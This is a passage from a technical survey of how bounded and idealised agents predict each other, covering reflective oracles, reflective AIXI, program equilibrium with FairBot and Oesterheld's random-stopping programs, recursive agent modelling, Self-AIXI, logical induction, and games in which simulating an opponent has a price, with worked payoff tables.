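The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *r*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

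- If *r* is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes *r* equal to 1.
- If *r* is greater than 1/2, the program outputs 0 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, which makes *r* equal to 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so *r* must be exactly 1/2. The coin isn't always fair, since the same reasoning gives *r* = 0.3 if the program asks about a threshold of 0.7 instead. The program can contradict any single answer but not the odds the oracle gives, because the oracle must give a definite answer only when the threshold differs from the true probability.

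### Choosing a move with one question

An agent could try to compare heads and tails by running a model of the whole game many times. If the game contains another agent that does the same, neither finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent a program *E* that it asks about but doesn't run. If *V* is the expected reward from an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, then *E* outputs 1 with probability

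$$\frac{V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1}{2}$$

The probability that *E* outputs 1 is greater than 1/2 exactly when heads is the better move. The agent therefore asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0.

Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that A and B play heads in matching pennies. A wins by matching, so its program outputs 1 with probability *b*. B wins by differing, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If *b* were greater than 1/2, the oracle's answer would make A play heads. B's program would then never output 1, so B would play tails and *b* would be 0, contradicting the assumption. Any other values except *a* = *b* = 1/2 lead to a similar contradiction. Each agent queries the oracle once and then moves, so no chain of simulated copies forms.

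Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play. For example, when two drivers meet on a road and each must choose a side, one oracle leads both to keep left and another leads both to keep right. If the drivers used different oracles, they could both reason correctly from the answers they got and still crash.

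Ordinary computation can replace the oracle for a limited set of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues take *n* questions about programs, each of which calls the oracle at most *c* times and only with questions from the same set. They turn these questions into a game with *n*(2*c* + 1) players, each with two actions, and any Nash equilibrium of the game provides suitable answers. Ten questions with up to three calls each give a game with 70 players and 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, combinations of actions, so the method is practical only for very small sets or games with a helpful structure.

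### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to build a class of environments for a version of AIXI. The class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable environments. The agent's own weighted mixture of these environments is also in the class, because the oracle fills in the probabilities that are missing when programs run forever.

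The agent also has to be able to compute its best action. Calculating the values of two actions to more and more digits doesn't always show which is better, since the values might be equal. The oracle breaks such ties at random, which is harmless because the actions are equally good. The best policy is therefore computable with the oracle, and a rival that follows it belongs to the class. Unlike two AIXIs, two of these agents have a grain of truth about each other.

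Nachbar's result does not apply to the construction because it violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that works through a list of all programs. In round *t*, it asks the oracle about program *t* and takes the action that program is less likely to take. If program *t* is deterministic, the policy is certain to differ from it in that round. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one sometimes takes an action to which Wyeth and colleagues' policy gives no probability.

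Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because the class is countable and the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also set the missing probabilities of programs that run forever so that two actions have exactly equal values. This answers the objection mathematically, but it gives the oracle a power that a real forecaster lacks. A program that only estimates how likely B is to play heads has no way to make its estimate exactly the required number.

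### Learning an unknown game

A grain of truth is not enough to ensure that players learn to play well if they don't know the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing what game it is. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Player 2 always plays heads, so Player 1 wins two rounds in three. Player 2 never tries repeating tails, tails, heads, which would win every round.

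Both agents are acting optimally given their priors. Each prior puts a very high probability on environments where the agent never gets reward again if it departs from its current policy, so the agent changes its behaviour only if it already expects very little reward. Player 2 still wins a third of the rounds, so it judges experimenting too risky. Its prior includes the true environment, but it never collects the evidence that would show that departing from its policy is safe.

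Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts as if that environment were the true one. It draws again once only a small fraction of the value of future rewards remains. If each round counts for 99% of the one before and the fraction is 1%, the agent follows each draw for 459 rounds. Sometimes it draws an environment in which experimenting is safe, and so learns what it would otherwise have missed.

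Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best reply approaches 1. This holds in any computable game with any number of players. But the agents learn only about situations that arise, so they may still respond badly if someone makes a move that hasn't been played before.

### The cost of computing the oracle's answers

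No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit computable, so a program can approximate its answers and will eventually settle on them. Policies that use this oracle are also limit computable, unlike AIXI.

Their program puts all possible questions in a fixed order and builds tables of answers. A *k*-partial oracle is a table for the first *k* questions. It states the probability of answering 1 to each question as a multiple of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The search goes as follows:

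1. Take a table for the first *k* questions.
2. Run the program in each question for *k* steps, using the table whenever the program consults the oracle. Try every combination of coin tosses and add up the probabilities of the outputs.
3. Reject the table if one of its answers violates a reflective condition.
4. If the table passes, add another question and use a grid twice as fine. Each earlier answer may move by at most one step on the new grid.
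5. If no extension passes, go back a level and try another table.

Each of the *k* questions has 2<sup>*k*</sup> + 1 possible answers, so there are (2<sup>*k*</sup> + 1)<sup>*k*</sup> tables at level *k*. The last column gives a rough upper estimate for one check, in which *k* programs run for *k* steps over up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations of coin tosses.

| Level *k* | Possible tables | Steps to check one table |
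|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 729 | 72 |
| 5 | 39,135,393 | 800 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 102,400 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁸ |

Both papers on the construction give the number of tables at the first level as two, but their definition also allows the answer 1/2. The number of tables is an upper bound on how many the search examines, because it moves on as soon as it finds an extension that passes. Even so, one table at level 9 can have about 20 million extensions.

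The search goes back to each level only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when this has happened. Suppose B runs for a million steps and then plays heads. Until *k* reaches a million, B's program has produced no output, so any answer about B passes the check. If the table had the wrong answer, later adjustments could not correct it, because even together they are too small to turn a 0 into a 1. The search would have to return to the level where the question first appeared and rebuild the table from there.

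At level one million, there are about 2 to the power of 10¹² possible tables, a number with about 300 billion digits. Simulating B directly would take one million steps multiplied by the slowdown factor. So when B's program finishes without consulting an oracle, simulation takes far less computation. The oracle is useful when simulation would never end, but in those cases the approximation has no time bound.

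An agent with a real reflective oracle needs only one query, however long its opponent thinks. The theory doesn't count the steps needed to answer that query, so A no longer needs at least *s*/*f* times as many steps as B. These results show that equally powerful agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, but not that they could compute those beliefs within a time budget.

### Known and unknown games in the 2025 version

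In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved their results for two actions. They suggested that Bayesian players with a reflective oracle meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in a known repeated game, but they didn't construct the class of policies this requires. Wyeth and colleagues construct that class and extend the theory to any finite number of actions. They also correct the earlier claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

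In their model, each player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' past actions. It expects each opponent to follow some policy that is computable with the oracle, and plays the best reply to a mixture of all such policies. From some round on, play looks approximately like an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If the players of matching pennies care almost only about the present round, they end up tossing nearly fair coins, even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply and never needs to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when heads and tails have the same value.

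The main difficulty is constructing a mixture that belongs to the class it describes. The simplicity weights that AIXI uses add up to less than one, so the mixture leaves some probability unassigned. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that samples from the mixture and rescales it. To rescale, the program needs the probability that it would itself have given to the history so far. It finds this probability by binary search, querying the oracle about its own code without running itself.

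They also treat games whose rules are unknown. The players use Thompson sampling and don't need to know at the start that other players exist. For any computable game, the probability that each plays within ε of its best reply again approaches 1. But Thompson sampling has to draw an environment from the prior, so the weights must add up to one and a program must be able to estimate them. This result, unlike the one for known games, therefore doesn't cover AIXI's usual simplicity weights.

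Wyeth and colleagues doubt that independent players would all have the same reflective oracle. They suggest that sharing one might be more plausible for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Requiring a shared oracle is a serious restriction, because the oracle also coordinates the players when a game has several equilibria. Even with a shared oracle, reflective AIXI needs unlimited computing power, as Wyeth and Hutter pointed out.

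### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts and treats its own actions as free choices. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each of their hypotheses is a universe, meaning a program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what a similar agent will do.

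This changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A thinks that B will make the same choice as A with probability *c*, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs from the beginning, A expects 3*c*/4 if it cooperates and 1 − 3*c*/4 if it defects, so it should cooperate if *c* is greater than 2/3. If B is a copy of A, *c* is 1, so both cooperate and receive 3/4 instead of the 1/4 they would receive if both defected. This reasoning is evidential decision theory, which chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the action is taken. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of an action, so it recommends defection even against a copy, because A's choice doesn't cause B's.

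A prior that favours short programs makes such similarities more likely. If an agent takes 10,000 bits to describe, two copies of it take only slightly more, while two unrelated agents of that size take about 20,000. The paper proves that a simplicity prior over universes always includes some dependence between the agent and its environment. The strength of this dependence varies with the universal machine, so the prior alone doesn't determine how much A should infer about B from its own choice.

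These agents need a class of universes that contains agents like themselves. A reflective oracle provides one, and the paper also proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about a single mixture of all universes rather than about arbitrary programs. One such question is "given this history, is the next bit 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The universes in the mixture may consult the same oracle.

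| | Reflective oracle | Oracle of the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers questions about** | any program that uses the oracle | one universal mixture |
| **Programs that run forever** | may add arbitrary probability to the outputs | add nothing |
| **Agents' priors** | may differ | must be the same |
| **Calls to the oracle** | no limit | a fixed number for each output bit |
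| **Planning** | unlimited horizon | finite horizon, approximate values |

Before writing each bit, a program computes how many calls it may make and then keeps to that number. This limit is not a time budget, because the program can run for any length of time between calls.

The paper proves that, with either oracle, universes containing these agents belong to the agents' own hypothesis class. Groups of these agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to the others' actions. Agents that use the inductor have to look further ahead and estimate values more precisely as time passes.

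Fixing the planning horizon would save time, but it can keep an agent from ever reaching the best policy according to its own beliefs. For any fixed number of planning steps, the paper constructs a computable environment and a universal machine for which this happens, even though the agent's hypothesis class contains the true universe throughout. So even if accurate predictions of others took no computation, an agent could still go wrong by cutting short the computation of its object-level action.

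### Optimal predictor systems

Vanessa Kosoy's optimal predictor systems are an attempt at mutual prediction with limited computing time. Each predictor is a polynomial-time program, and the quantity it estimates may depend on the other predictors' outputs. A predictor is optimal if no competing program with similar resources has a noticeably smaller average squared error as the problems grow. Kosoy proved that interdependent predictors can all be optimal at once. Agents that use these predictors to compare their actions play a time-limited counterpart of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

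The guarantee for optimal predictors covers only their average error in the limit of large problems, so a predictor can be wrong about a particular opponent. The predictors also need short strings of outside advice, and the proof that suitable advice exists doesn't provide an efficient way to find it. The theorem doesn't establish how often A and B would forecast correctly with a million steps each and one round of matching pennies to play.

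## Ways to predict an opponent without running it in full

A can check whether B has the same code by comparing the two texts, which takes about one step per character. This is enough to make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code. Suppose A cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. B's designer then does best by submitting the same program. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. However, a single extra space in B's code makes both programs defect. To cooperate with opponents whose code looks different, A has to predict what they will do, and researchers have looked for ways to do this faster than running them in full.

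### Stopping the simulation at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. If both players use this program, each simulation can start another, but every simulated program has probability ε of cooperating without simulating further. The chain of simulations therefore ends with probability one, and every program above the last one copies its cooperation. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with the outright cooperation as the first round.

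The chain has 1/ε levels on average, counting A as the first. With ε = 0.1, the average is 10 levels, and the chain exceeds 50 levels in about 0.5% of games, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

The time this takes depends on how the programs run each other. Suppose each level needs *c* steps for its own work, and each program interprets the next one with a slowdown factor of *s*. The second level then costs *sc* steps, the third *s*²*c*, and so on. The chain reaches level *k* with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, so the expected total is

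$$c\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)s\bigr]^{k-1}=\frac{c}{1-(1-\varepsilon)s}\qquad\text{if }(1-\varepsilon)s<1$$

If (1 − ε)*s* is 1 or more, where *s* is the slowdown factor, the expected time is infinite, even though every chain ends. With ε = 0.1, keeping the expected time finite requires a slowdown factor below 1.11, which is unrealistic for one program interpreting another.

A larger ε shortens the chain but makes A easier to exploit. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, an opponent that always defects gets 1 when A cooperates outright and 1/4 otherwise. ε should be small enough that this opponent's average payoff is less than the 3/4 it would earn by cooperating.

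| ε | Average levels | Average payoff of a constant defector | *s* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.26 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |

When ε is above 2/3, a player does better by defecting. So if *s* is 3 or more, no ε gives both stable cooperation and a finite expected time.

When the copy of B calls for a run of A, A's interpreter can stop the slowdown from multiplying by starting that run directly instead of interpreting B's interpreter. Each level then takes about *sc* steps at any depth. With *c* = 2,000 and *s* = 10, a budget of a million steps covers 50 levels, so A runs out of time in only about 0.5% of games. To start the run directly, A must be able to recognise the call in B's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this difficulty by giving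 all programs a common function for running other programs.

A also needs a rule for what to do when it runs out of time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that defects whenever its simulation takes too long, even if the opponent would have cooperated. If A cooperates after a timeout instead, B could waste A's time on purpose and then defect. One commenter suggested a fixed allowance of steps, which each program shares with the copies it runs. Every chain of simulations then ends in time, but a copy with a small allowance may behave differently from the real opponent.

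Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, objected that the method seems wasteful, since with a small ε the programs simulate each other back and forth for a long time, which yields no new information. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that A could first check whether B is a program of this type. If it is, A can draw the length of the chain at random without running it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A doesn't need the length, because every chain between two such programs ends in cooperation.

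In matching pennies, the method gives A almost no advantage. A's simulation produces a move that B might make, but the real B draws its own random numbers and may run a chain of a different length. Suppose ε = 0.1 and both programs play heads when they stop simulating. Otherwise, A matches the simulated move and B plays the opposite. A then wins 50.03% of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chain's length doesn't matter because every length leads to the same move.

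### Several opponents and shared random numbers

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate. If it simulates both with probability 1 − ε, each level of simulation can contain twice as many programs as the one before. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2 the process may never end. At ε = 0.1, it ends only about 11% of the time.

In their own design, a program sets its simulation depth *T* by counting how many numbers in a random list come before the first one below ε. If *T* is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, so each copy finds a smaller count and no chain of simulations can be longer than *T*. The program then treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its move accordingly.

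Unless the programs store their results, they repeat the same simulations many times. For three players and *T* = 9, a program would make 4⁹ − 1 = 262,143 runs, only 27 of them distinct. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected time is infinite for small ε if the programs repeat these runs. If they store the results, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that they can choose a move from the history quickly.

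If all players read the same list of random numbers, programs of this type can sustain nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact copies can. The only condition is that each player gets more than the others could limit it to by working against it. With separate lists, some of these outcomes are impossible. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate, while a single defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The other two can deter a defector only if both hire a lawyer in the same game, which cuts everyone's share to 9. But each program detects only defections at smaller depths than its own, so a pirate that defects only when it draws a large depth often goes undetected. Because the other two draw separately, they also often fail to react together. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs with separate lists can keep all three pirates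 cooperating, unless a program may punish the others by not finishing.

### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

A proof about B's code can be much shorter than a run of B. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz and colleagues study programs that choose their moves by searching for such proofs. The simplest, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the logical system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

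Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Under this theorem, if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. The result is surprising because the two programs seem bound to defect, since each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, without giving hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

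P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains how the condition of Löb's theorem follows from their code. If a proof of P exists, both searches find it, and both programs then cooperate. The rest of the argument uses a self-referential sentence L, "if L has a proof, then P is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
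2. Together with L, this gives a proof of P.
3. If P has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, then P is true. This is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, step 2 supplies a proof of P. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The order in which a program looks for proofs matters. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld points out that the argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players. If each program looked for a proof that the other defects, and defected if it found one, the same five steps would lead both to defect.

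FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because it may search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters, so the argument works only if each proof it mentions is short enough. Critch proves a bounded form of Löb's theorem in which a single proof covers every *k* above some threshold. Applying it to a particular *k* only requires adding that number to the proof, which takes about log *k* digits, so the proof fits within the limit once *k* is large enough. The two programs cooperate even if their code and limits differ, as long as both limits are large enough. Critch's result covers programs like FairBot, but not everything in the 2014 paper. According to a note added to that paper in 2021, bounded versions of its results have yet to be proved.

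### How long a proof search takes

The simplest search tries every text of up to *k* characters. With an alphabet of 30 symbols and *k* = 1,000, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ texts. A budget of a million steps wouldn't cover even the 24.3 million texts of five characters. FairBot may stop early if it finds a proof, but against an opponent that always defects, it must finish the whole search before defecting.

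Still, two equals forecast each other correctly here. Each may take 10¹⁴⁷⁷ steps, and neither needs *s* times as many as the other, because neither runs the other's search. Checking a proof is also much faster than finding one. If B's designer attached a proof of a few thousand characters to B's code, A might be able to check it within a million steps.

The method works only for some games and some opponents. In matching pennies, A and B can't both act on correct proofs of each other's moves, since one of them has to lose. Cooper and colleagues also doubt that anyone could prove much about an opponent such as a large neural network, whose code is hard to interpret, though a simulation only has to run it.

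Proof-based programs can cooperate with Oesterheld's random stoppers. In the simplest case, a proof-based program A looks for a proof that if A cooperates, its opponent B will too. If B is a random stopper, this follows from B's code, because B either cooperates outright or copies A. A therefore cooperates. To copy A, however, B has to run A's whole proof search, which takes B *s* times as long as it takes A. With equal budgets, B can finish only if A finds its proof early. Otherwise B runs out of time, and if it defects after a timeout, cooperation fails even though A's reasoning was sound apart from leaving out the time limit.

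### Limiting the depth of the model

A can also decide in advance how many levels of "what B thinks that A thinks" to consider. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee developed the Recursive Modeling Method for this in the early 1990s. An agent builds a table of its own payoffs, then a table for each other agent, then tables for what those agents believe about the rest. It assumes all actions are equally likely where its knowledge ends.

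The number of tables grows quickly with the number of levels. An agent with three partners to model needs 1 table for one level, 4 for two, 13 for three and 40 for four. *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality* (Vidal and Durfee, 1995) therefore applies the value of computation to models of others, so that the agent adds a table only if it is worth the time it takes. To judge this, the agent estimates from earlier experience what the new table would lead it to do.

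They tested this on a pursuit game in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid. The last two columns use their formula for the total time, where one move takes 1 unit and each table takes 0.01 or 0.03 units.

| Method | Tables per move | Moves until capture | Total time at 0.01 | Total time at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 4 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 26.2 |
| Three levels | 13 | 22.4 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
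| Four levels | 40 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 38.1 |
| Selected tables only | 4.2 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
| Moving straight towards the prey | none | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With one level, the predators never caught the prey. Selecting tables gave nearly the same result as using four levels, with about a tenth of the work. However, the estimates came from stored situations that Vidal and Durfee had already analysed to three or four levels, and the results table doesn't include the time that analysis took. All the predators also had the same goals and way of calculating payoffs, so an agent could learn a lot about the others from its own stored results. An opponent that wants to be unpredictable would be a harder test.

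### When both agents stop at the same depth

*Bounded rationality via recursion (2009)* calls an agent *n*-th order rational if it plays the best reply to opponents of order *n* − 1. Such an agent always assumes that its opponent reasons one level less deeply than it does, so two agents of the same order are both wrong about each other's depth.

In matching pennies, suppose an agent of depth 0 plays heads. At each greater depth, A plays the move B would make one level below, and B plays the opposite of A's move one level below.

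| Depth | A's move | B's move | Winner at equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads | A |
| 1 | heads | tails | B |
| 2 | tails | tails | A |
| 3 | tails | heads | B |
| 4 | heads | heads | A |

At each depth from 1 on, one agent's forecast is right and the other's is wrong, and they swap roles with each extra level. If both have time for three levels, B wins, but if a slightly larger budget allows four, A wins. A wins every time if it goes exactly one level deeper than B, but only half the time if it goes two levels deeper. A therefore needs to know where B will stop. If both try to go one level deeper than the other, they continue until their budgets run out.

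Vidal (1997) notes that an agent can reach the next level by assuming that others learn and observe as it does. This saves time when the others are similar, but it doesn't remove the problem of equal depth. It also doesn't lead to cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, where an agent of any depth above 0 defects because defecting is the best reply to both moves.

### Self-AIXI

A learner may not need to look at B's code at all, and once it has learned a pattern, each forecast can take very few steps. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, apply this idea to the agent's own behaviour. AIXI searches through all its possible future plans. Their agent, Self-AIXI, predicts from its past actions what it will do later, and chooses only the present action:

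$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here *h* is the history, ξ is a weighted mixture of environments and ζ is a weighted mixture of policies. *Q* is the reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. The chosen action is at least as good as the predicted behaviour. Once that action is part of the history, ζ predicts slightly better behaviour, and the agent uses the updated prediction to choose its next action.

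Self-AIXI could shorten planning considerably because it doesn't have to find the best action in every branch of a plan. A ten-round plan for matching pennies has about a million branches. An approximate version of Self-AIXI could sample, say, 100 futures for each of the two present actions, and so simulate 2,000 rounds. Catt and colleagues compared small approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

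"Self-Predictive Universal AI" proves that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, which is another version of the grain of truth problem. It also needs a technical condition that the paper describes as plausible but doesn't prove for Self-AIXI. The theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to perform well. With a universal class of environments, Self-AIXI is also as uncomputable as AIXI.

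A saves time only in planning its own actions. B is still part of the environment, so A has to predict B through ξ, which takes as long as before. If A uses a simple learner in place of ξ, it can easily meet its deadline, but it may need many rounds of experience. For instance, if B's move depends on both players' moves in the last ten rounds, there are again about a million cases, and a learner that treats each case separately has to see nearly all of them. If B is A's equal and calculates for a million steps before each move, such a learner may be unable to find any pattern in B's moves.

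### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to the results of computations too long to run. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in the sentence "B plays heads in round 500" pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the algorithm sets new prices, while a separate program proves more theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader that computes its trades in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

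Suppose B's code makes it play heads in every third round, but B takes so long over each move that A can't run it in time. A trader could keep buying heads for those rounds and collect the money when the slow proofs arrive. To prevent unlimited profits, the price of heads for those rounds has to approach 1 before anyone has finished the computation. If half of B's moves are heads and no polynomial-time trader can find a pattern in them, the price approaches 1/2. It also approaches 1/2 for a diagonal opponent that plays heads whenever the price of heads is below 1/2. As with a reflective oracle, the forecast is then consistent but doesn't help A choose a side.

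These results hold only in the long run. A finite number of wrong prices gives a trader only a finite profit, so the requirement allows the first million forecasts to be wrong. The algorithm is also very slow, because each day it runs more traders and searches for prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical construction, not a practical method.

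So neither Self-AIXI nor logical induction guarantees that A will have a useful forecast of an opponent that is its equal by the deadline for a single decision. A fast learning algorithm can still help A over a long series of games if B repeats itself. In the first round, A has no past moves to learn from, so it can only learn about B from B's code.

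## Games in which simulating the opponent has a price

If B knows that A pays a price to run B's code, B can expect A to skip the simulation sometimes, and can cheat in the hope that this is one of those times. How often A should simulate then depends on how often B cheats, and vice versa. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this problem by adding an extra action for one player to an ordinary two-player game. For a price *c*, this player learns what the other is about to do and then plays the best reply.

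Only one of the players can simulate the other. The price of doing so is in the same units as the payoffs and represents whatever the simulator gives up, such as money or computing time. The simulation always predicts the other player's move correctly, even when that move depends on a coin toss. The simulated player can't tell whether a simulation has taken place.

### The trust game

A has $100,000 in savings and can hand it to B, an investment program. If A trusts B and B cooperates, they share a profit of $50,000. If B defects, it keeps the savings and the profit. A can also walk out, in which case neither gains anything. Or A can pay a programmer $7,000 to run a copy of B in a sealed-off environment, and then trust B only if the copy cooperates. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, A's first.

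| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **A walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, B would defect against anyone who trusted it, so A walks out. With the last row, another equilibrium appears, in which both players randomise. Let *d* be the probability that B defects. A's average payoffs are

$$\text{trusting blindly: } 25(1-d)-100d \qquad\qquad \text{simulating: } 25(1-d)-c$$

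These are equal when 100*d* = *c*, so at a price of 7, B defects with probability 7/100. If B defected less often, A would do better to trust B blindly every time, and B would then defect every time. If B defected more often, A would do better to simulate every time, provided that simulating was still better than walking out, and B would then never defect.

A's probabilities follow from B's payoffs. Suppose A simulates with probability *p* and otherwise trusts blindly. B gets 25 if it cooperates and an average of 150(1 − *p*) if it defects. These payoffs are equal when *p* = 5/6, so A trusts blindly with probability 1/6.

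A then earns 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 on average, and B earns 25. A is 8.75 worse off than if cooperation were certain: it spends 5.83 on simulations, misses 1.75 in profit when B defects, and loses 1.17 in savings that B takes.

At any other price, B defects with probability *c*/100 and A earns 25(1 − *c*/100) − *c* = 25 − 1.25*c*. This reaches zero at *c* = 20, and above that price A does better by walking out. Kovařík and colleagues' list of equilibria for this game also changes at *c* = 20.

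| Price | B defects | A simulates | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| above 20 | at least 20% | never | 0 | 0 |

The chance to simulate doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the old equilibrium still exists alongside the new one. If A expects B to cooperate no more than 28% of the time, simulating B at a price of 7 earns A at most 25 × 0.28 − 7 = 0, so A walks out without simulating. B then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. This equilibrium disappears only if somebody pays A to simulate, in which case A always simulates and B always cooperates.

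### The value of the information

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulation as the difference between what A would earn if it always knew B's action and the most it can earn without knowing:

$$\text{VoI}(\pi_B)=\sum_b \pi_B(b)\,\max_a u_A(a,b)\;-\;\max_a \sum_b \pi_B(b)\,u_A(a,b)$$

Here π<sub>B</sub>(*b*) is the probability that B takes action *b*, and *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*, *b*) is A's payoff. In the trust game, if B defects with probability *d*, this value is 100*d* when *d* is at most 1/5 and 25(1 − *d*) when *d* is larger. It never exceeds 20, so simulating B is never worth a higher price, however B behaves.

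If A simulates some of the time but not always, the value of the information must equal its price. Otherwise A would either always simulate or never simulate. When a single agent chose its thinking time, perfect information about the opponent was worth a fixed 15 ticks because the opponent's habits were fixed. Here, B's habits adjust until the value of the information equals its price.

For the same reason, lowering the price of simulation need not make A simulate more often. A's probabilities have to keep B indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the price isn't part of B's payoffs. When the price falls, A still simulates five times in six, and B defects less often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the price changes, the simulator's probabilities stay the same and the other player's change linearly, except at a finite number of prices where the kind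 of equilibrium changes.

If A can simulate B at a price *c*, an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when *c* is at least the value to A of knowing B's move in it. In matching pennies, both players toss fair coins in equilibrium, and knowing B's side would raise A's average payoff from 1/2 to 1. Tossing coins therefore remains an equilibrium when *c* is at least 1/2. When *c* is below 1/2, A simulates in every round and earns 1 − *c*, while B earns nothing.

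### Who gains and who loses

In matching pennies, as in any zero-sum game (a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss), the option to simulate never hurts the simulator or helps the other player.

Both players gain from simulation in the trust game, and Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to a class of games they call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium if B could publicly commit to an action before A chose. If the price of simulation is low enough, and B does equally well whichever of A's best replies A chooses, some equilibrium with simulation is better for both players than every equilibrium without it. In that equilibrium, B nearly always takes the action it would have committed to, and the probability that it cheats falls in proportion to the price.

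Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose A invites B to start a business that will earn each of them 100. B will keep its share in an account with a four-letter password, which A could try to guess. A successful theft would raise A's payoff to 200, but a wrong guess would send A to prison, with a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, A won't try, so B can safely accept. But if A can cheaply simulate B choosing the password, A will steal the money. B foresees this and declines, so neither earns the 100.

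In some games, the best price for simulation is an intermediate one. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game that is unfair to A if A never simulates and unfair to B if A always does. Either player can refuse to take part, so both profit only when simulation is neither free nor too expensive to use. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that determining whether simulation would help in a given game is computationally hard in general.

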